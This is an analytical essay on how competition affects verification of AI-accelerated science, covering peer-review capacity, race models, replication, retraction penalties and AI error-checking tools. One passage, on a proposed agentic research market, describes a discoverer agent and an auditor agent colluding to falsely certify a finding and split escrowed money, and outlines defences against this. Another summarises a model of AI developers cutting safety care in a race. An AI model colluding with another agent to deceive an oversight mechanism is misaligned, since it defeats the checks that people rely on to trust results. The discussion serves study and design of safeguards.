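# Competitive Pressure and the Verification of AI-Accelerated Science

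## How scientific findings are checked, and what rivals gain by checking less

In science, verification means using people, experiments or software to check that a claimed finding is correct before others rely on it. For example, reviewers read a manuscript for a journal, a second laboratory repeats an experiment, or a drug regulator examines trial data. Many such checks are done to meet a verification requirement, which is a rule, norm or condition of sale that specifies the checks a finding must pass before a given use. Checks take time, which matters because priority, the credit for a finding, goes to whoever announces it first. Whoever gets the credit often gets patents, contracts and funding as well.

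In AI-accelerated science, AI systems do much of the work of producing hypotheses, proofs, analyses or designs, and they can produce results faster than people can check them. A laboratory that waits for the checks risks pre-emption, where a rival announces the same finding earlier and gets credit for being first. The laboratory can shorten the wait by relaxing verification, which means dropping, shortening or weakening a check. Some people expect competition to weaken verification requirements. Others expect buyers and rivals to reward whoever checks, and a third group thinks many checks were too slow to begin with.

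### The kinds of check

The easiest checks to arrange are those researchers make on their own work, such as rerunning an analysis, going over a proof again or asking a colleague to look for flaws. They bear the expense and delay themselves, and the only way they can reject the work is by not publishing it. Outsiders usually cannot see whether any of these checks happened. AI adds to this checking, although it saves labour elsewhere. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

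In expert review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to outside specialists, most of whom work unpaid, on their own or their employers' time. The author waits, often for months. The editor can reject the paper, but the author can still submit it to another journal or post it online as a preprint, without review. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, breaks down where a reviewer's time goes. A specialist can often form a first view of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Checking validity takes much longer, because the reviewer must identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Prose obscures how these parts connect, so every reader has to reconstruct the argument.

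Replication checks a finding by going back to the data or the experiment. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) rank such checks by what each can support. Running the original code establishes only that the code produces the stated outputs. Reproduction, in their usage, means recreating the results with substantially the same data and procedure. Replication requires new, independently gathered evidence, so it bears on whether the finding generalises. The second team or its funder pays for the work. It usually happens after publication, so it doesn't delay the original authors, and nobody can use it to block publication. A failed replication damages a claim, but the paper stays in print unless its authors or the journal retract it.

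Mathematicians can check results more strictly by writing formal proofs in a language such as Lean. Software checks each logical step and rejects any proof with a gap, no matter who wrote it. Nearly all the work is in translating the argument into the formal language, which the authors or volunteers must do. Ma describes a tool that divides this work by splitting a long theorem into a graph of short claims, which many people, including some who are not expert mathematicians, can settle separately. An author who wants a formal proof before announcing a result has to wait for the translation. Anyone can then rerun the check with little effort, but it covers only the formal text, which may not match the theorem in the paper.

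Some products, such as new drugs, cannot legally be sold without a regulator's approval. A drug company pays for the trials and, in many countries, also pays an assessment fee. Both the company and patients have to wait during this process. Most research never comes before a regulator. A laboratory with a new theorem or material can announce it without anyone's permission, and it alone decides how much checking to do first.

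### Output and checking capacity

Elsevier publishes more than 3,000 journals, and its parent company, RELX, reports each year how many manuscripts they receive and how many people handle them. The figures below come from RELX's *2024 Annual Report* and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The reports give most of these figures as "more than" a number, so the changes are approximate.

| Elsevier | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
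|---|---|---|---|
| Articles submitted | 3.5 million | 4.2 million | +20% |
| Expert reviewers | 1.7 million | 1.9 million | +12% |
| Editors | 36,000 | 37,000 | +3% |
| Articles published | 720,000 | 795,000 | +10% |

According to Ma, such a system can keep up only if the effort needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can supply. On Elsevier's figures, reviewers would have had to spend about 7% less time on each submission in 2025 than in 2024 to keep their individual workloads level. Editors can relieve reviewers by rejecting more manuscripts without sending them for review, but submissions per editor also rose, from about 97 to about 114. An editor working at that pace relies partly on how competent a paper looks. Ma worries that AI has made it easy to write a competent-looking paper, which used to take real work that kept out some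 of the weak ones.

In RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), the chief executive, Erik Engstrom, told investors that submissions had continued to grow, rising by more than 20% in the first half of the year, while published articles rose by 7%. He attributed the rise in submissions to more researchers, more research spending and tools that make researchers more productive, and he thought that worries about research integrity might also be sending authors to well-known publishers. He expects growth to slow to low double digits, still above the high single digits of earlier years. Engstrom presents the widening gap between submissions and publications as deliberate selectivity, which may well be right, but selecting papers also takes work.

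Springer Nature's submissions grew even faster than Elsevier's, rising by more than 30% in 2025 to 3.1 million, according to Achim, so business taken from other publishers is unlikely to explain all of Elsevier's increase. Both totals overstate the growth of research, because a manuscript that one journal rejects is counted again when it goes to the next. The preprint server arXiv is less affected, since authors normally post a paper there once. Its submissions rose by 14.3%, from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025, according to figures that Achim collected. For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that scientific publication grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

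Achim cites Silverchair data, covering eight years of a major submission system, in which the share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years, so about as many were accepted as before, which fits a stagnant supply of reviewers better than a shrinking one. Achim also notes that capacity depends on the number of reviewers, and Elsevier's pool grew. AI did not start the decline, since at six journals in ecology and evolution the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

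Software could help check more papers. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service, reports that Springer Nature used nearly 60 AI tools on more than 1.5 million papers in 2025, for purposes including screening, editorial evaluation and research integrity. Screening a paper for signs of trouble is easier than establishing that its claims are correct, and Zong and Zhang judge that automated systems still miss many serious errors. Two of the three works they cite for this date from 2025, so this judgement may become outdated. Ma makes a more durable argument, that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while a better checker must still go through each paper in turn.

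A shortage of checkers also makes errors less likely to be found after publication, because there are more papers for each expert. Laboratories consider how likely an error is to be found when they decide whether to check their own work.

### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are racing to the same finding. The first to announce it gets a reward of 100, in some mix of credit and money, and the second gets 20. If both check their results or both skip checking, each has an even chance of coming first and an expected reward of 60. If only one skips checking, it always comes first. Without checks, 15% of results contain errors. Checking finds and fixes all of them, and its only drawback is the time it takes. A laboratory loses P if someone exposes an error in its result. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate any real race.

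A laboratory that skips therefore expects to lose L = 0.15 × (chance of exposure) × P. Its expected payoffs are:

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory checks | 60 | 20 |
| Laboratory skips | 100 − L | 60 − L |

Against a rival that checks, skipping changes the payoff from 60 to 100 − L. Against a rival that skips, it changes the payoff from 20 to 60 − L. The gain is 40 − L in both columns, and 40 is half the gap between the prizes. Skipping pays, then, whenever

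(error rate) × (chance of exposure) × P < ½ × (first prize − second prize).

If errors are always exposed, the threshold is P = 40 / 0.15, or about 267. If they are exposed only half the time, it is about 533. Even the lower penalty is more than two and a half times the prize for winning. The penalties have to be this large because 85% of unchecked results are correct, and a laboratory that skips the checks on those incurs no penalty.

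Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Defecting here means skipping checks while the rival does them, or breaking an agreement to check. If P = 100 and errors are certain to be exposed, then L = 15. A laboratory that skips expects 85 instead of 60 if its rival checks, and 45 instead of 20 if its rival skips. Both therefore skip, which makes the race even again, and each expects 45 instead of the 60 it would expect if both checked. If nobody ever exposes errors, L is zero and the laboratories lose nothing by skipping together. The people who rely on the results then bear all the harm, which economists call an externality. Above the threshold, checking is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the laboratories need no agreement.

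The required penalty also depends on the second laboratory's reward and the AI's error rate. If the second laboratory got 60 instead of 20, because its field gave real credit for independent confirmation, the required penalty would fall from 267 to 133 when errors are certain to be exposed. If the reward stayed at 20 but better AI cut the error rate from 15% to 5%, the required penalty would triple to 800, because a laboratory that skipped the check would still be right nineteen times out of twenty. More reliable AI would thus weaken the private motive to check, even though each skipped check would do less harm on average.

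### When the penalty depends on the rival

So far P has been the same whatever the rival does, but it may depend on whether the rival checks. A laboratory that publishes an error looks more careless when everyone else checks than when nobody does. Suppose P is 300 when the rival checks and 100 when it does not, and errors are again certain to be exposed. The expected loss from skipping the check is then 45 if the rival checks and 15 if it does not.

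| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory checks | 60 | 20 |
| Laboratory skips | 55 | 45 |

Now each laboratory's best choice is to do whatever its rival does, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. If both laboratories check, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both skip checking, although both would be better off if they checked. Doubt about whether the rival will check is what keeps a laboratory from checking. Proof that the rival will check is therefore enough to make checking the better choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only make skipping more profitable.

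A laboratory needs strong proof, however, that its rival is checking. If it puts the probability of that at p, it expects 20 + 40p from checking and 45 + 10p from skipping, so it checks only if p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Cooperation also depends on errors being exposed, because the loss of 45 that deters skipping applies in full only if every error comes to light. If the chance of exposure falls below about 89%, the expected loss drops below 40 and the laboratories are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A shortage of reviewers could cause this change even if the laboratories' motives stayed the same.

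### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications make skipping checks look more tempting than it often is. In the model, a laboratory that skips them is certain to win, but if skipping saves only a week and raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 60%, the gain shrinks from 40 to 8 and a penalty of 53 is enough to deter it. The laboratories race only once, so neither can punish the other in a later race or build a reputation. The model also leaves out buyers who would pay more for checked results and journals or regulators that could block unchecked ones.

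Other omissions have the opposite effect. Real checks cost money and miss some errors. If they caught only half the errors, a laboratory that checked would still run half the risk of exposure, and the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would double, to 533. The model also treats checking as all or nothing, but a laboratory can cut back gradually, which rivals will find harder to notice.

With ten laboratories, where one wins and the other nine receive 20 each, a laboratory that alone skips checking gains 72 before penalties. If the other nine already skip it, the tenth gains only 8 by joining them. A moderate penalty would therefore not stop the first laboratories from skipping checks, but it would deter the rest.

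Finally, the payoffs include only the laboratories' own gains and losses. They leave out the harm to patients who take a drug because of a false result, and to those who go without a good drug while the checks run. The thresholds for predicting when rivals will skip a check therefore don't depend on how many lives the check saves.

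## The case that competition weakens verification

Some people think verification requirements won't last unless someone outside the competition, such as a regulator or a funder, enforces them. They reason that if laboratories ignore the harm their errors do to other people, someone else has to make them take it into account. They argue that careless laboratories grow faster than careful ones, that rivals push each other into taking less care, and that easily produced output wears out the people who check it. None of these arguments depends on scientists being dishonest, and because they rest on separate models, refuting one does not refute the others.

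### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate 100 laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which covers everything it does to avoid reporting effects that aren't there. Effort slows a laboratory down: in each round it starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One in ten of the new hypotheses it tests is true. It recognises a true hypothesis with probability W, its power, and wrongly finds support for a false one with probability

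α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

In the simulation, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. In real life, graduate students carry their supervisors' habits into their own laboratories.

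The equations show which habits spread. With power fixed at 0.8 and no replication, they give:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as much, mainly because it gets more false positives, and so it leaves more successors. In the simulations, average effort kept falling and false findings came to dominate the literature, though no laboratory intended this. The least careful laboratory also publishes more true findings, about eight per 100 rounds compared with five for the careful one. But it publishes 60 false findings alongside them, so how much harm it does depends on how hard it is to tell the true findings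 from the false ones.

A large enough penalty made checking worthwhile in the race between two laboratories, but a severe penalty did not sustain effort in a model by Smaldino and McElreath. They made a laboratory lose 100 times what a finding had earned if it failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. They attribute this to the way success is rewarded at the top. In a simpler version of the model, frequent replication gave careful laboratories the higher average payoff, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and earned the most. The luckiest cases matter more than the averages because new laboratories descend from the top ones.

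The penalty is weaker than it sounds, however, because replicators choose from as many as a million past results and a laboratory lasts only about 100 rounds on average. Most papers are not retested while the laboratory that wrote them still exists. The simulation shows that a harsh penalty fails when it is rarely imposed, but it doesn't test a harsh penalty that is usually imposed soon after publication.

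In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and reproduced four of its five main figures. The fifth depended on a coding error. With the error fixed, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies, because quick, careless replications were an easy way to publish, and then fell again. Effort still declined, and the original conclusion held.

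It is unclear how fast this would happen in practice. The simulations ran for a million rounds, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, although Smaldino and McElreath expect deliberate copying of successful laboratories to speed up the process. Their evidence from real science covers 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over five decades of appeals to do better. This supports their claim that such appeals don't work, but their model predicts that power would fall, and the reviews show it staying flat.

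They expect the result to hold if negative findings are harder to publish or if less effort raises output, though they did not run a full sensitivity analysis. Institutions can change at least the first of these conditions. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) points to registered reports, where a journal reviews the research plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the result.

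### How rivals lower each other's care

Selection works even if laboratories ignore one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that pay attention to their rivals. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI, but say it also applies to other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival (not effort, as in the previous model). In the two-laboratory race, where second place was worth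 a fifth of first, e would be about 0.8.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the cut costs ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

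s = μ/(en),

or full care if μ is at least en. More rivals mean less care because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

How much care a team takes depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes less care if it is weak and can take more if it is strong. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. A higher μ means that capability matters more in the race and cutting care matters less. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1.

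| μ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More rivals and more knowledge of capabilities usually raise the danger, but not always. When μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take less care and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when teams care less about losing. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. The danger is never higher when teams don't know even their own capability, but laboratories can hardly avoid knowing what they can do.

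Teams can also act on false beliefs about their rivals. Truthout's opinion article *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit* (2026) attributes OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, to false rumours that Anthropic had solved it. But according to the same article, OpenAI also had its proof put into a form that software could check.

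The model fits science imperfectly. In the model, a team that causes a disaster always suffers from it, whereas a laboratory that publishes an error suffers only if someone exposes it. Carelessness is therefore more tempting in science than in the model. On the other hand, the losers of a scientific race can gain by finding a mistake in the winner's result, which is not possible in the model.

People in a laboratory experiment responded to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or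 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would lead participants to choose Safe development more often, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it in the next round nearly doubled, as one would expect in an assurance game. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Everyone in the experiment was racing, so it cannot show whether people take less care in a race than outside one. That question is better studied with field data, such as those the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein collected on races to determine protein structures.

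### How cheap output uses up reviewers

Selection and racing both predate AI, but Achim asks what happens to peer review when AI makes research easy to produce. In his model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal's editor sees only its scope, meaning how much it attempts. The editor decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want that scrutiny because it establishes the value of their work.

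As long as ambitious papers are expensive to produce, scope helps to reveal quality. A weaker researcher stays away from the ambitious category if

value of the extra scrutiny ≤ extra cost of producing the larger paper.

Suppose, for illustration, that the scrutiny is worth 10 units of effort to a weaker researcher and the larger paper takes 12 extra units to write. Imitating stronger researchers then isn't worthwhile, but it becomes so if AI cuts the extra effort to 3 units. The editor can respond by demanding even larger papers, which take longer to check, by narrowing the gap in treatment so that strong papers get less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more, or by no longer distinguishing between them. Under Achim's assumptions, none of these responses keeps reviewers' time as productive as it would be if the editor could see quality directly.

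Reviewers in the model are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour of work to establish more knowledge. When weak papers take up more of each hour, reviewers give less time, which adds to the original loss. The size of this effect depends on how strongly verified knowledge depends on reviewing time. If 1% more time would yield 0.5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given, each loss grows by a third.

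Achim proves that, beyond some level of technology, further cuts in production costs can never raise verified knowledge or reviewers' time, and may lower both. The decline can level off if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. It continues indefinitely only under extra conditions, chiefly that better researchers have an advantage in papers that call for more scope and less scrutiny. Achim doesn't establish when the turning point comes, so the growth of Elsevier's reviewer pool in 2025 doesn't refute the prediction.

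The result depends on several assumptions:

- Researchers know the quality of their work and the editor doesn't, but the editor can see its scope at no cost.
- AI eventually makes a paper of any given scope almost free to produce, while the time needed to check ever larger papers grows without limit.
- An extra hour of review establishes more when the work is better.
- Reviewers decide how much time to give before they see which papers they will get, and AI does not make that time any less costly to them.

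If the editor could see quality, the decline would disappear. Weaker researchers would gain nothing from imitation, and making research easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' time.

Some evidence suggests that the signals are failing. Achim cites work by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success in manuscripts written without AI, but with less success in those written with its help. Mathematics journals already receive more AI proofs than their editors can vet, according to Scientific American.

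You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, let researchers choose how rigorous to be, which Achim's model does not. Reviewers can properly check only a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearances, while authors divide their time between making the work sound and making it look good. If γ is the return to polishing appearances in a paper that nobody checks, authors stop working on soundness altogether when (1 − q)γ exceeds the return to the first bit of work on soundness. When twice as many claims arrive as reviewers can check, q is a half, so γ must be more than twice that return. When ten times as many arrive, γ needs to be only about 11% higher than that return. You, Cao and Gurevych call collapse inevitable only if checking capacity stays fixed, and they want AI to expand it.

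### The Fields medallists' declaration

Some leading mathematicians already see the effects of haste. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Three days earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

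The signatories object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They write that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or cite the earlier work they build on. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying, sometimes until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of quick answers will replace that process. Their point is similar to Achim's, that once answers are easy to produce, having one no longer shows that anybody has understood something new.

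The declaration complains about explanation, credit and understanding. It does not claim that the announced results are wrong or that companies failed to check them, so it is better evidence that rivals rush than that they get things wrong. It calls on mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently, but it does not propose any verification requirement, waiting period or ban, or name anyone to enforce one. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 went further, asking for more public oversight of the AI industry and for mathematicians to set their own standards, as The Next Web reports. The medallists felt they could not wait, though Tao regretted that they had not consulted as widely as the Leiden group.

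More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but not all mathematicians agree. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote a post about his decision not to sign. In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. For example, mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, but the example is fair.

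### What the view has to assume

In all of these models, being careful means giving something up. Effort slows a laboratory down in Smaldino and McElreath's model, care slows a team down in Armstrong and colleagues', and reviewers' time becomes no less scarce in Achim's. This premise is the most open to doubt, because AI can speed up checking as well as production. Achim himself shows that better checking technology would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers give. The premise looks weakest in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof and AI can increasingly write one. It is much more plausible for drug trials, because software can't shorten the wait to find out whether patients survive for five years.

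The view also depends on outsiders having trouble telling good work from bad. Otherwise journals, employers and buyers could reward care directly. Formal proof helps only partly here too, because it can settle whether a theorem is true, but editors still have to judge whether the theorem matters. Achim's notion of quality also includes whether it matters.

The case also depends on competitors being unable to enforce the checks themselves. Smaldino and McElreath argue that careful scientists who cooperate produce better knowledge for everyone but gain no career advantage from it, so careless rivals still displace them. Armstrong and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that rivals could build trust, share discoveries or merge. Their model also gives a reason to do so early, before teams know who is ahead.

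Even if all this is right, an outside enforcer might still fail. Achim's editor is nearly such an enforcer, because she doesn't compete with the researchers, sets the rules in advance, and chooses the best rules available. Verified knowledge can still fall because she cannot see which papers deserve the scrutiny. An enforcer would need an independent way to judge the work, as well as the power to hold it back.

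## The case that competition can reward checking

Others think buyers and rivals can do much of an enforcer's work without being told to. A buyer paying for a finding wants to know that it is true, and a rival who proves it false can win back some of the credit. A laboratory that expects both kinds of scrutiny has a good reason to check its work before announcing it. If this is right, outside rules would add little, because careless work already hurts the laboratory that does it.

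### Buyers who test before they pay

Drug companies show the buyer's motive most clearly. They often start from a published claim that some molecule in the body drives a disease, and turning that claim into a medicine can cost hundreds of millions of euros. Testing the claim first is worthwhile if

cost of the test < (chance that the claim is wrong) × (money saved by stopping early).

At Bayer, a thorough test sometimes took three or four people six to twelve months, which is cheap by comparison even if only one claim in ten is wrong. The failure rate was much higher when Bayer scientists reviewed 67 of the company's early projects in 2011. The company's results fully matched the published ones in only 20–25% of them. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reported a worse record at the biotechnology company Amgen, where scientists tried over a decade to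 confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six. When a test failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, sometimes in the authors' own laboratory. They had deliberately picked papers that reported something completely new, so the success rate for ordinary papers may be higher.

These companies checked because it saved them money, as this view predicts. But the checks didn't penalize the people who had published the claims. Begley and Ellis don't name the 47 papers that failed, and the Bayer team knew of no retractions among the studies behind its projects. Some of the papers Amgen couldn't confirm had already led to hundreds of further publications. A company also has little reason to announce a failed test, since that would save its competitors the cost of running their own. A buyer's test therefore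 puts much more pressure on a seller who is paid only after passing it, such as a small biotechnology firm selling a drug candidate, than on a university laboratory that is rewarded for publishing.

### Rivals who expose errors

Rivals, unlike buyers, want errors to become public. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), a Stanford group that builds its own AI agents for mathematics, ran their checking tool, OSVerify, on 11 OpenAI preprints in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. In all 11, they found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Liu (2026), who helped build OSVerify, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and within days had withdrawn three and revised fourteen.

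Exposing an error takes work, however, and the benefits are shared. If one of ten competing laboratories refutes a false result, the others also benefit without doing the work. The laboratory that refuted it needs some extra reward, such as publicity for its tool. Such publicity is easy to get by finding a mistake in a famous laboratory's work but hard to get by finding one in an obscure paper.

### What an exposed error costs

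Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured how much scientists' reputations suffer when a journal retracts one of their papers. They compared citations to the earlier, unretracted work of 1,737 authors with citations to papers that had been cited at similar rates before the retraction. If someone other than the authors had reported the problem, each earlier paper received 6.9% fewer citations a year on average. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five or more. A typical author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost about as many citations a year as the retracted paper. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an estimate that citations to authors' other work fall by 10%, or by 20% if the retraction involved misconduct.

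When authors reported the error themselves, their earlier papers showed no measurable loss of citations, although the retracted paper still lost 86% of its citations. Lu and colleagues suggest that scientists may be rewarding honesty, or that the errors authors report may be more innocent. Rewarding honesty would encourage corrections, but would also make it less risky to announce first and finish checking later.

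These penalties are large enough to worry a scientist, but they are rare. In Lu and colleagues' data, journals retracted about 0.14 of every 1,000 biomedical papers. If 1% of papers deserved retraction (an illustrative figure), journals caught about one in 70 of them, and the penalty would have to be about 70 times as large to deter carelessness as much as certain retraction would. Retraction rates were rising, so the gap may have narrowed since. Milder forms of exposure are more common but do less damage. *Self-correction in science* reports that a failed replication seems to reduce a paper's citations much less than a retraction does, if at all.

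### Access to strict markets

Strict rules in one large market can make checking profitable elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his book *Trading Up* (1995). US law lets California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the federal government does. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell there, and other states later adopted them. Once a firm has paid to comply with a rule, it gains if its competitors must comply too. German carmakers, which already met American standards for their exports, later supported tighter limits in Europe.

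The same reasoning applies to a drug company that wants to sell in a country with a demanding regulator. It needs trials that satisfy that regulator, and using those trials everywhere may be cheaper than running a second, weaker set for other markets. This requires only one strict regulator with a large enough market, not an agreement among all regulators. But it also requires that someone be able to keep the product out, so the effect does little for theorems, preprints and other findings that nobody needs permission to use.

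### Paying for checks directly

Where the market doesn't reward checking, a funder could pay for it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for markets in which AI agents do research and trade the results. When a finding starts to earn royalties, a program holds part of the money in escrow, where neither side can spend it yet. The market then offers a replication bounty, a payment to an independent laboratory for trying to reproduce the finding. The withheld money goes to the agent that made the discovery if the attempt succeeds, and everyone building on the finding is notified automatically if it fails.

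In the race between two laboratories, with a 15% error rate and errors certain to be exposed, a laboratory had to risk losing about 267 before checking became worthwhile. First prize was only 100, so withholding all of it would not be enough. The laboratory would also have to stake about 167 of its own money, which it would lose if the finding failed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest such stakes to deter falsified negative results, but warn that they favour rich institutions, which can afford to lock money away for longer. Even without a stake, the bounty would still protect people who wait for the replication, but someone other than the laboratory would do the checking.

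Tomašev and colleagues also warn that the agent behind a finding and the agent auditing it could collude to declare a false finding confirmed and share the money released. Suppose 100 is in escrow and the two would lose a combined stake, S, if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, they expect to gain 90 and lose 0.1 × S, so S must exceed 900 to deter them. With a 50% chance, just over 100 is enough. The proposed defences are to choose auditors at random, hide the discoverer's identity and other auditors' verdicts from them, and take away the stakes and permissions of agents caught cheating. Tomašev and colleagues think this would make collusion highly unlikely, but they haven't tested the design. Certifiers paid by their clients face a similar temptation even without a secret agreement. A more basic difficulty is that a payment program can't directly check that an experiment took place,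 so it must rely on a report from a person or a secured instrument.

### Cheaper checking with AI

AI could strengthen this case by making checks faster and cheaper. Researchers would then gain less by skipping them, and any rival could afford to look for errors. Three groups have measured how many known errors AI systems find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested their own product on mathematics and computer science papers whose errors had led to corrections or retractions. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted errors in AI papers and also had people verify the errors their checker flagged in published papers.

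| Test | Known errors | Found by the best system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 | 90% | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 | 60% | 17% of 316 flags |

The best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper. Pooling every system's results raised the total to 93 errors. The seven errors still missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reviewer would have asked about. Authors seem willing to use such tools when they are free and quick. Google offered its tool to authors before two computer science conferences, and over 90% of those who answered its surveys said they would use it again. At one of the two, a machine learning conference, 35% of respondents said the tool had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

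False alarms take up some of the time saved. Only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other found the Google tool's feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The choice of model also matters a great deal. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three smaller, freely available models, and all of them reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they checked, so their reports would not help an editor choose among papers.

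Nie and colleagues try to control false alarms by dividing the work. One AI proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each is real and serious enough to sink the result. Let p be the share of results that are valid, r the share of invalid ones the tool rejects, and f the share of valid ones it rejects by mistake. Experts must then review, for each valid result they find,

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

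results on average. If 5% of results are valid, experts without the tool must review 20 to find one. With f held at 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid answers to research-level mathematics problems, which would cut the number to about nine. A version with further training rejected 90% on competition problems, which would cut it to three. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models for these tests, so stronger ones may do better.

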